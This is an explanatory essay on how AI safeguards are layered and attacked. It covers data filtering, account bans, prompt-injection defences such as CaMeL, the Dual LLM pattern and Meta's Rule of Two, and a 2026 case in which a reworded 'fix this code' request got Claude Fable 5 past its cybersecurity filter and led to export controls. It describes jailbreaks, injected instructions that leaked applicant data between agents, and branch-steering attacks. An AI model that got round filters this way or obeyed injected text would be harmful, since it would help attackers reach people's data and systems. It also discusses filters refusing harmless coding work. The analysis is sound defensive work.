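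Filtering and circuit breaking together also resisted prompts containing 16 solved examples, and attacks on the model's internal activity, better than filtering alone. But no model resisted an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the missing text. Retraining presumably undid the circuit breaking, the supplied text made up for what the model had never learned, and neither attack interfered with the other. Different kinds of layers are less likely to share a weakness, but an attacker can still defeat them one at a time.

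The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost around $100 to rent. Good data may be harder to get. The dataset O'Brien and colleagues used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect that a truly dangerous dataset would need expertise that few people have. They admit that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They also note that if an attacker can find the missing information with a search tool, the model adds little to what the attacker could already do.

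Adding a third layer did not help. The team wrote documents full of false biology and mixed them into the training data, hoping that models would learn the wrong facts. The documents often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subjects, perhaps by making the vocabulary more familiar. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

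These models were small, and the method seems to work better for keeping out facts than for preventing behaviour. In other studies, removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably make models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude, whereas a laboratory technique may appear in only a few documents.

Removing training data would complement a hosted model's filters, because a jailbreak can't extract a fact the model never learned. But biologists using the model would lose access to that knowledge too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep it in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. The protection would then depend largely on how well the company knows who its users are.

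### Layers outside the model

Identity checks, logs and account bans increase the penalty for each failed attempt, as the castle builders did by shooting from the walls. They don't have to judge any single request correctly to do this. McKenzie and colleagues report that they sent so many harmful requests during exploratory attacks on Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic would have banned the account if it had not approved the research.

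Bans matter much more when the attacker needs many tries. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for UK AISI's attack, that the company closes an account after 50 flagged tries and a new account costs $20.

| Attacker's position | Tries needed | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell the three layers apart | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | $400,000 |
| Can tell which layer blocked | 300 | 6 | $120 |
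| Has practised elsewhere | 40 | 1 | $20 |

The ban policy is the same in every row, but it is a serious obstacle only in the first. Hiding the layers and banning accounts therefore support each other, and a company that does only one gets much less protection.

Outside layers are less independent than they look. An account ban usually begins with a filter's flag, so an attack that the filter misses doesn't count towards a ban either. A log helps only if it records exchanges that no filter flagged and somebody examines them. A ban also depends on identity checks, because it does little to stop a user who can easily open another account. On GPT-5, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the harmful conversation that McKenzie and colleagues had produced, but only after the model had finished its answer, so better identity checks would not have stopped that answer. The service then became stricter, but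 gaps in the identity checks let the researchers start new conversations that it did not connect with the old one.

An identity check can fail because of a stolen passport or a bought account, which have nothing to do with how a prompt is worded, so it shares few weaknesses with a filter. It is probably the most independent of these layers, but it doesn't stop a vetted user who turns out to be malicious. It also does little against prompt injection, where limiting what an agent may do is more useful.

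A company can also repair its safeguards after a breach. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted that the answers McKenzie and colleagues obtained were harmful, and fixed some of the weaknesses. How far a repair sets an attacker back depends on whether feedback lets the attacker tell the layers apart. If it does, and the developer repairs one of three layers, finding a new way past that layer takes about 100 more tries. The developer also has to learn of the breach first, through a report or detection, and a criminal with a working jailbreak has reason to use it sparingly and tell nobody.

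## Agents designed so that a successful injection can do little

Filters and refusal training try to keep an attack from succeeding. An agent that reads strangers' emails will probably obey a prompt injection eventually, so some designers restrict what the agent can do afterwards.

The idea predates language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing secure computers. Testers of many different systems had always found some way to read data without permission, and nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Universities still teach the principles, and Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reprints the original pages for a security course.

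One of the eight principles is least privilege, which OWASP also recommends for websites. An assistant that summarises email doesn't need to send any, so it shouldn't be able to. This restriction limits the damage from a mistake, whoever caused it.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every request to use a resource. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. A language model can't provide one, which is why the NCSC calls it a confused deputy.

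With fail-safe defaults, the system refuses everything that no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer this because if a permission is missing, a legitimate user is refused and complains, so the mistake gets noticed. If the system instead allowed everything that no rule prohibits, a missing rule would let an attacker in, perhaps without anyone noticing. Filters work like lists of prohibitions, except that they learn their entries from examples.

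### CaMeL on one request

In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", which describes a system called CaMeL. CaMeL builds on "The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants" (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model can use tools but never receives text from untrusted sources, and a quarantined model processes that text but has no tools.

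Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with an example from the DeepMind paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the notes contain his email address and the document's name. The privileged model sees only this request and turns it into a short program, roughly like this:

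```
notes    = latest_meeting_notes()
title    = extract("the document Bob asked for", notes)
address  = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
document = fetch(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It marks the notes as untrusted because other people may have written in them. For each `extract` line, it passes the notes to the quarantined model and stores the answer. It can require the answer to be in a particular format, such as an email address. The privileged model never receives the notes or the answers, so nothing in them can add a step to the program.

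The interpreter also records where each value came from. Since the address came from the notes, it is untrusted too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such agents mathematically, includes a similar example and concludes that changing untrusted text cannot affect a value that still counts as trusted.

If an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes, the quarantined model finds the false address, and an assistant with only Willison's two models would send the document there. CaMeL's interpreter checks a policy before anything is sent. The policy might require the user's approval for email to anyone the user doesn't already know, in which case the user would see the unfamiliar address and could refuse.

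The attacker could instead change the document's name, so that Bob receives a list of salaries. The check on the recipient would pass, because the address is Bob's. To stop this, the policy would also have to check whether Bob is allowed to read the salary list. Even then, CaMeL would send the wrong document if he were. The split between the models fixes which steps the agent takes, but only the policy protects the values used in those steps.

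The quarantined model's job is simple enough that a small model could do it on the user's own computer. If it did, the company that runs the privileged model would never see the notes.

### Results and costs on AgentDojo

Independent tests on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated office and travel tasks, show that CaMeL stops attacks but can make an agent much less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. With no attack present, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks, against 59 for the rival. Some of CaMeL's apparent security could come from the agent giving up before it reaches the injected text. The SecureClaw team also had to adapt CaMeL's software for the test, which may have hurt its performance. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% from an earlier evaluation.

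A perfect score against fixed attacks is weak evidence on its own. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with an adaptive attacker, which had six rounds to improve each injection and learned only how often it had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rate against the detector PIGuard rose from 0% with fixed attacks to 28% with adaptive ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, because it relies on where text came from, which rewording an injection doesn't change. On four of the five models, it also caused the largest drop in the number of ordinary tasks completed.

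Other systems that restrict an agent's actions reduced task completion less. Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7 percentage points, though Ma also helped to develop ROPE. DRIFT relies partly on a language model to judge whether outside text conflicts with the user's task. Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against it from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. The rate is still low, but the increase suggests that adding a model's judgement to such a system brings back some of a filter's weakness.

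CaMeL also needs more computation, because it calls a second model to read untrusted text, though this is a less serious drawback than the tasks it leaves unfinished. Assuming that GPT-4 takes one to two seconds per call, Tallam and Miller estimate that a task with ten emails to read could take more than 10 seconds, which they consider too slow for many customer-facing chatbots.

### When one agent gives orders to another

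CaMeL's protection can disappear when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. One took requests from the user, one searched a database and one sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague called Julie. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database.

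The instruction didn't affect the plans of the first two agents. But the agent in charge then put the summary, with the instruction still in it, into a request to the messaging agent. The "untrusted" label was lost between the two agents, so the messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents pass instructions and data separately, much as a parameterised query does, with the labels attached to the data. On their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The 0.2% understates the risk of the separate version, which has a known hole, presumably because few of the test's attacks exploited it. The fix made agents somewhat less useful, but the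 loss was smaller with stronger models.

### Six simpler patterns

Many applications don't need a design as elaborate as CaMeL. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents could be both useful and safe. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to achieve this, and CaMeL is an example of the one they call code-then-execute.

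| Pattern | Restriction | A task it rules out | What an injection in outside text can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Summarising an email | Nothing the agent does |
| Plan-then-execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads outside text | Doing whatever a to-do list says | The content of a planned call |
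| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only, say, yes or no | Writing a summary of several reports | The answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools never sees outside text | Choosing the next step from an email | Extracted values, such as an address |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Work whose steps nobody can foresee | The content of a planned call, if the policy allows it |
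| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Matching an answer to the user's exact wording | The data in the answer |

The remaining risk can be small. Under map-reduce, an injection in a file can make an assistant that is looking for invoices count that file as one, but an attacker could achieve the same by sending a real invoice. Plan-then-execute allows more harm. If an assistant has planned to email today's schedule to the user's boss, an injection in a calendar entry can't change who receives the email, but it can change every word of the message.

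Context minimisation is unusual because it protects against the user. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a huge discount. If the system turns the customer's message into a database search and then deletes the message, the model writes its quote without seeing the customer's argument.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply because a developer only has to look at what an agent has access to. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these:

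- input that an attacker could have written
- access to private data or sensitive systems
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must not work unsupervised. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does.

Meta gives the example of an inbox assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's private email. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless the user approves the draft. The rule excludes an assistant that reads mail from anyone, searches the inbox and replies on its own, which many people would like to have. Meta concedes that some popular uses don't fit the rule, such as agents that work in the background without anyone to approve their actions.

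Opening a web address can also count as communication under the rule. Meta's travel assistant has private data and reads the web, so it may open only addresses that a trusted source has supplied. If the assistant could make up an address, it could include the user's data, and the site's owner would receive that data with the request.

An agent that meets the rule can still do harm. It could send spam if it reads the web and communicates freely but has no private data, or give its user false information if it has private data but can't communicate. Meta says the rule is meant to prevent only the worst consequences of prompt injection.

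### A proof, and the order of events

An agent can move between these combinations during a session. Meta suggests that an agent could browse the web first and open private files later, once it can no longer communicate. Whether this is safe depends on the exact order of events, which Dongol analyses mathematically in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026).

Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same restrictions but never obeys an injection. In simplified form, let O(s, x) be what an attacker sees when the user's private data is s and the attacker's text is x. An agent leaks the difference between two possible values, s and s′, if for some text x

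O(s, x) ≠ O(s′, x).

The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't also learn from the reference agent. Suppose an assistant's job is to send the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who uses an injection to get the calendar gains nothing, because an ordinary request would have worked too. If the attacker gets a password reset code, that is a leak, because no meeting request would make the reference agent send one.

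Dongol proves that injections add no leaks if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could use. A proof-checking program has verified this result. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model doesn't use private data to decide when to obey. It covers only agents that fix their plan in advance.

Removing an agent's tools partway through a task doesn't protect private data it already has. An agent might read an email, then give up its ability to send, and only then open a private file. This order protects the file, but an injection in the email could already have sent out any private data the agent kept from an earlier session. In Meta's example, the agent would therefore have to start with no private data, including in the user's request.

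An agent that has to reply to an email can't give up the ability to send messages before it reads the email. The user can approve the reply instead, but Dongol shows that the protection depends on what the approval covers. If it covers the next use of the email tool, an injection can use that approval to send private data, and the system then blocks the user's own reply. Approval of the exact message allows only that message to go out. Even then, an attacker who can measure when the reply arrives may learn whether the private data matched the approved message.

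A system that blocks everything, or most of what its user wants, would also pass Dongol's test, so developers still have to measure how many tasks an agent completes.

### Who writes the rules, and who approves the exceptions

Someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's rules for cloud access difficult, so he is nervous about asking ordinary users to write such rules. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect large organisations to end up with hundreds of tools and inconsistent, duplicated rules. They suggest keeping shared rules in one place, in a purpose-built language. That would reduce repetition, but somebody would still have to decide who may receive which documents. Websites face the same problem with Content Security Policies.

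User approvals are a weak point too. An agent that asks its user for approval 40 times a day makes about 14,600 requests a year, and if one comes from an attacker, the user has to notice it after clicking "yes" to thousands of harmless ones. Even experts make this kind of mistake. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Tallam and Miller propose that agents ask for approval less often. Reading public information would need no approval, moving a file would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data was involved, and sending email or money would need stronger checks. This seems sensible, since people are more likely to read requests carefully when they see few of them. But an attacker can freely trigger any action that never needs approval, so someone has to judge correctly which actions are harmless.

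### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Some requests let outside text determine what an agent does. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the agent has to take its instructions from the list, and an attacker may have added to it. Ma and colleagues found that such tasks were the easiest to attack. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two groups of more precise requests.

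Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. On many of the open-ended tasks, however, Progent and DRIFT did so by allowing only tools that read information. This stopped attackers from making the agent pay a bill, but it also stopped the agent from paying one when a genuine entry on the user's list called for it.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write the whole plan in advance for agents that use a computer through its screen, with a branch for each situation the model could predict. These agents seem even harder to plan for, since they normally look at the screen before every click. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo plans. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

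Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts at each of 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved. On the first attempt, it solved 31 of the tasks, or 28%. The quality of the plan mattered more than the model that read the screen, so newer planning models may do considerably better.

Attackers can also exploit the branches. A plan might include a step that closes any cookie notice, and an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to the attacker's website while the agent was still following its plan. Control-flow integrity had the same weakness in C programs, where attackers could choose among the permitted destinations.

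In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested 74 branch steering attacks. Of these, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against an agent with a fixed plan, so planning in advance gave almost no protection. When the team limited which destinations and values each branch could use, no attack succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of its performance on ordinary tasks. The team designed both the defence and the test, so other researchers may find attacks that still work.

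### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

In February 2026 OpenAI announced an optional ChatGPT setting that applies such limits. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that the setting switches off some tools and restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages. An injection in a stored page can still reach the model, but the model can't send data to an attacker by opening a web address, because no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Ordinary software enforces this limit, so an attacker can't remove it by manipulating the model. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "confinement", which meant letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it.

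Of the three properties in Meta's rule, Lockdown Mode restricts communication with the outside world and leaves the agent its private data and untrusted input. Willison (2026) thinks this is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making an assistant much less useful. Willison also points out that the setting implies a determined attacker may be able to get data out of ChatGPT without it. OpenAI says that most users don't need Lockdown Mode and recommends it for people at higher risk. Most people will therefore keep the extra features and depend on the model and its filters to resist injections.

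Businesses that build their own agents have to set the limits themselves. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid login can let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. Security teams also have to check who the agent is acting for. These checks are another application of complete mediation, and they take more work than giving an agent an employee's password.

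### When the answer is the harm

All these limits apply to what an agent does with its tools, so they offer little protection when the user is the attacker. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and builds its plan from it, so even an honest user can compromise the plan by pasting in text from a malicious website. Tallam and Miller suggest screening requests for suspicious phrases, which would mean relying on a filter again.

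Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may not need the model to use any tools, because the answer itself is harmful. A policy that controls who receives the user's documents would not normally stop the user from reading that answer. A developer could still apply least privilege to the knowledge itself by keeping dangerous material out of the model and letting only vetted users consult it, as O'Brien and colleagues propose. If a model open to the public already has the knowledge, something has to judge each request and answer, and that judgement can be wrong.

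## Claude Fable 5: a reworded request, an export control and a stricter filter

A filter can correctly identify what a request asks for and still be unable to determine whether to block it. This happens often in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders both want a model to find the flaws in a program. In June 2026 a dispute about one such request led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide.

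### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has no cybersecurity filters and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use Anthropic's models to secure important software. Anthropic had given an earlier version to about 50 partners in April. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic limited access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

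Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another model on its answers. When a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. On a set of hacking tasks, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody tried to evade them in that test. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests, some using 30 published jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none.

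These tests were static, but the attackers in an external bounty programme could adapt. They found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

Anthropic had set the filters to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 1, requests become dangerous at 0.7, and the filter blocks everything above 0.3. If a rewording lowers scores by 0.2, a probably harmless request that scored 0.45 gets through, but a dangerous one that scored 0.7 still scores 0.5 and is blocked. An attacker would have to lower the dangerous request's score by at least 0.4 to get it through.

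### What Amazon's researchers did

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security and a former Microsoft security specialist, to review the researchers' report. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account.

The researchers asked Fable 5 to review code for security issues, using open-source programs with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused, but when they asked it to fix the code, it did. Through several manual steps, they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified a number of flaws and in one case wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns were mainly about this ability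 to write demonstrations, which security engineers call proofs of concept (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*).

Repairing a flaw and demonstrating it are closely related, as the PIN program from the discussion of memory corruption shows. In that program, typing a fifth digit could make the user an administrator. A programmer who has repaired it will want a test that enters five digits and checks that the user has not become an administrator. Running the same test on a computer that still has the old version makes the user an administrator.

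In a large modern program, triggering a flaw is usually only the first step of an attack. An attacker with a proof of concept knows where to look for the flaw, but the proof of concept may only crash the program. To take control of the machine, the attacker must still get past defences such as address randomisation.

### The order of 12 June

Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that Anthropic was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down.

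The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time. But reporters saw copies of the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to put interim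 controls on new technologies essential to national security, and a rule about products that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Press accounts of Lutnick's reasons seem to conflict. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reports that he feared foreign military intelligence services could use the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both can be right if Lutnick named a risk without giving evidence for it. That would fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specific details. Anthropic says it heard about the jailbreak only verbally.

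The order also relied on an untested reading of the law. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### Ordinary repair work or a security risk?

Moussouris argues that the Amazon researchers had not got around a safeguard in any meaningful sense. Defenders need a model to find a flaw, repair it and write a test to confirm the repair, and she thinks no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the signatories didn't dispute that such models could find flaws and write working exploits,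 but argued that other models could too.

Anthropic's tests support them on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

However, these results cover only the examples tested. The Amazon researchers used known flaws, some of which may have been easy to find. Neither their work nor Anthropic's comparison could establish what Fable 5 would do with the same request and a program whose flaws were undiscovered. A model has to look for flaws before it can fix them, so such a request might draw on much of the ability that the filter was meant to restrict. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its most powerful models. Officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous capabilities, according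 to Fortune (2026), but they gave no public evidence that would allow a comparison.

Officials still had some reason to be cautious. Several companies had warned them within a day, and a government can restore access to a model but can't take back an exploit that a foreign service has already obtained. They were probably concerned about more than the jailbreak, because the order also covered Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity filter to bypass. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that they also worried about unauthorised Chinese access, which better explains the restriction on Mythos 5.

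In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had made that evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested the new safeguards and the original ones, including the filter whose weakness had helped to prompt the order, and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

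The order applied to one company, which is the hardest thing about it to defend. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, although both could do what Amazon had reported. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the capability was unique to any model and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, and Just Security notes that some observers thought the government was targeting the company.

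Moussouris seems right to describe the request as ordinary defensive work. An attacker could send the same request, so it wasn't necessarily harmless, but the public evidence doesn't show that it gave attackers anything they couldn't already get elsewhere.

### When two people send the same words

A better classifier would not have resolved the dispute. If attackers and defenders are equally likely to send a request, its content is no evidence of which of them sent it. Similarly, a word that is equally common in spam and legitimate mail doesn't help a statistical spam filter tell them apart.

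Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model to fix the security flaws in a popular open-source program, and one of them is an attacker. The odds that a given request is the attacker's are 1 to 999, and filtering on the text doesn't change them. Blocking the request stops one attacker and 999 defenders. Training the filter further can't solve this, because the text doesn't show whether the sender is an attacker.

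Asking users to prove the code is theirs wouldn't help much either. Anyone can download an open-source program, and companies have to secure a lot of code they didn't write.

The needs of attackers and defenders differ more at later stages of an attack. Fewer defenders need a chain of exploits that works against a particular kind of server, or help moving between machines inside a network. Anthropic roughly follows this distinction, treating finding flaws as ambiguous and building a chain of exploits as clearly harmful, though it blocked both for Fable 5. Professional testers hired to break into a company's systems do need the later steps, so a filter can misjudge those requests from their text too.

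### The new filter and its price

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, writing that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

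Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. This is a static test of one technique, so it doesn't measure how often the filter would stop someone who kept rewording the request. It also doesn't show that Amazon's researchers had found the only wording that worked.

In exchange, the filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this when it announced the filter but didn't say how many more. If the filter wrongly flagged one more coding request in every 200, a programmer who sends 100 a day would have one more diverted every two days on average. Coding agents send many more requests than people, so their users would notice sooner. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block this behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and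 the filter did so to some extent.

The filter diverts requests to Opus 4.8, which makes it less disruptive for users but also less of an obstacle to attackers. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so an attacker who repeated Amazon's request could still get everything in the report unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervened. The new filter therefore withholds only what Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. That could matter a great deal for a harder program, but it probably took very little away from attackers in the cases that started the dispute.

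### "Narrow or very expensive"

Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent all jailbreaks. Its aim for Fable 5 was that any jailbreak should either unlock only a little or be very hard to produce. Monitoring should then catch the attacks that succeed. To make this monitoring possible, Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who would prefer that it didn't.

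Fairly good evidence suggests that broad jailbreaks take a lot of work to find. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations took part in thousands of hours of testing before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. But much of that work may fall only on the first attacker to find one, as it did with the institute's automated attack on Anthropic's biology filter.

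Amazon's bypass was at the other extreme. Fortune (2026) reported that it was a plain request of three words, so it met Anthropic's aim only because it was narrow. How much protection that narrowness gives depends on the attacker. Suppose an attack has four steps: finding a flaw, writing an exploit, getting into a network and moving through it. A jailbreak that helps only with the first step leaves a novice stuck at the second, but it may be all the help a skilled criminal needs if they can already do the other three.

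Monitoring is also weaker against this kind of bypass. Someone searching for a universal jailbreak triggers the filter repeatedly, whereas a request to repair code looks like many other requests. Once Anthropic knows what to look for, it can search its stored data for past misuse, but only over the previous 30 days.

Anthropic objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no company could release a new model. This is probably correct, because the UK's AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. A government that wants to act only on serious jailbreaks therefore needs a way to identify them.

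### A scale for jailbreaks

When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it was drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria. The last column below gives a rough, unofficial estimate for Amazon's bypass, based on public accounts.

| Criterion | What makes the score high | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do things that existing tools, including weaker models, can't | Low for the flaws in the report, unknown for harder ones |
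| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of offensive task | Low, since it mainly found flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try and needs little skill | Medium, because the request was simple but the scripts took manual work |
| Discoverability | Anyone can find the technique online | Low at first, high once the press had described it |

If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before June, they would still have disagreed about the first row, but they would at least have known what to test. The Commerce Department could have run the same request on several models, using programs whose flaws were not public, and compared the results.

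Anthropic didn't say in the draft how the four scores combine, and a bypass that is easy to find but unlocks little could rank high or low depending on the weights. A developer also has an interest in rating jailbreaks of its own model as minor, which is a reason to involve competitors and governments in the scoring. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and by then a severity score can only speed up the response.

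Capability gain also depends on what other models can do. If a free model reaches the same level six months later, an old jailbreak's score falls even though nobody has fixed it. That is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but a lower score doesn't mean the world is safer.

By September Anthropic had begun using severity grades in its own reports, including the system card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic wanted the scale to become a common standard, which would require other companies to use it too.

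Together with the draft, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. Researchers can use it to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5, and Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Such a programme gives a developer the chance to fix a weakness before anyone else hears of it. In June, launch to shutdown took three days, and the members of Congress asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. The programme is voluntary, so a company that is seriously alarmed may still contact the White House first.

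### What attackers have been doing

Records of real misuse suggest that many attackers use fairly simple methods. Cisco Talos, the network company's security research group, read attackers' prompt logs and reported on 4 August 2026 that they contained mostly simple claims of permission. A July report had described a criminal tool built on jailbroken Claude models.

A claim of permission works for the same reason as the request to fix code. Professional testers also say they have permission from the company whose systems they are attacking, and they are telling the truth. The model can't check with the company. If it accepts every such claim, it will help criminals, but it can't reject them all without becoming useless to testers.

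Logs like these are probably not a fair sample of attackers, because careful attackers are less likely to leave their prompts where researchers can read them. Still, the logs are evidence that a developer can stop a lot of misuse by ignoring claims it can't verify, even without solving the problem of universal jailbreaks. The developer then needs another way to recognise people whose claims are true.

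### Checking who is asking

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though only Fable 5 had cybersecurity filters. The government allowed this because Mythos 5 went to a list of named organisations. In Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick's letter refers to an annex that identifies them, and Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

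Identity helps because it can change the odds where the text of a request can't. Suppose a million people want a model's help with finding flaws, and 1,000 of them are attackers. Suppose also that an identity check admits 90% of the defenders and 1% of the attackers. It then lets in

899,100 defenders and 10 attackers,

so the attackers' share falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 90,000. The check also turns away 99,900 defenders, nearly 100 for every attacker. These percentages are invented, and the few attackers who pass would probably be the most dangerous, since they have stolen a good identity or work for a legitimate employer.

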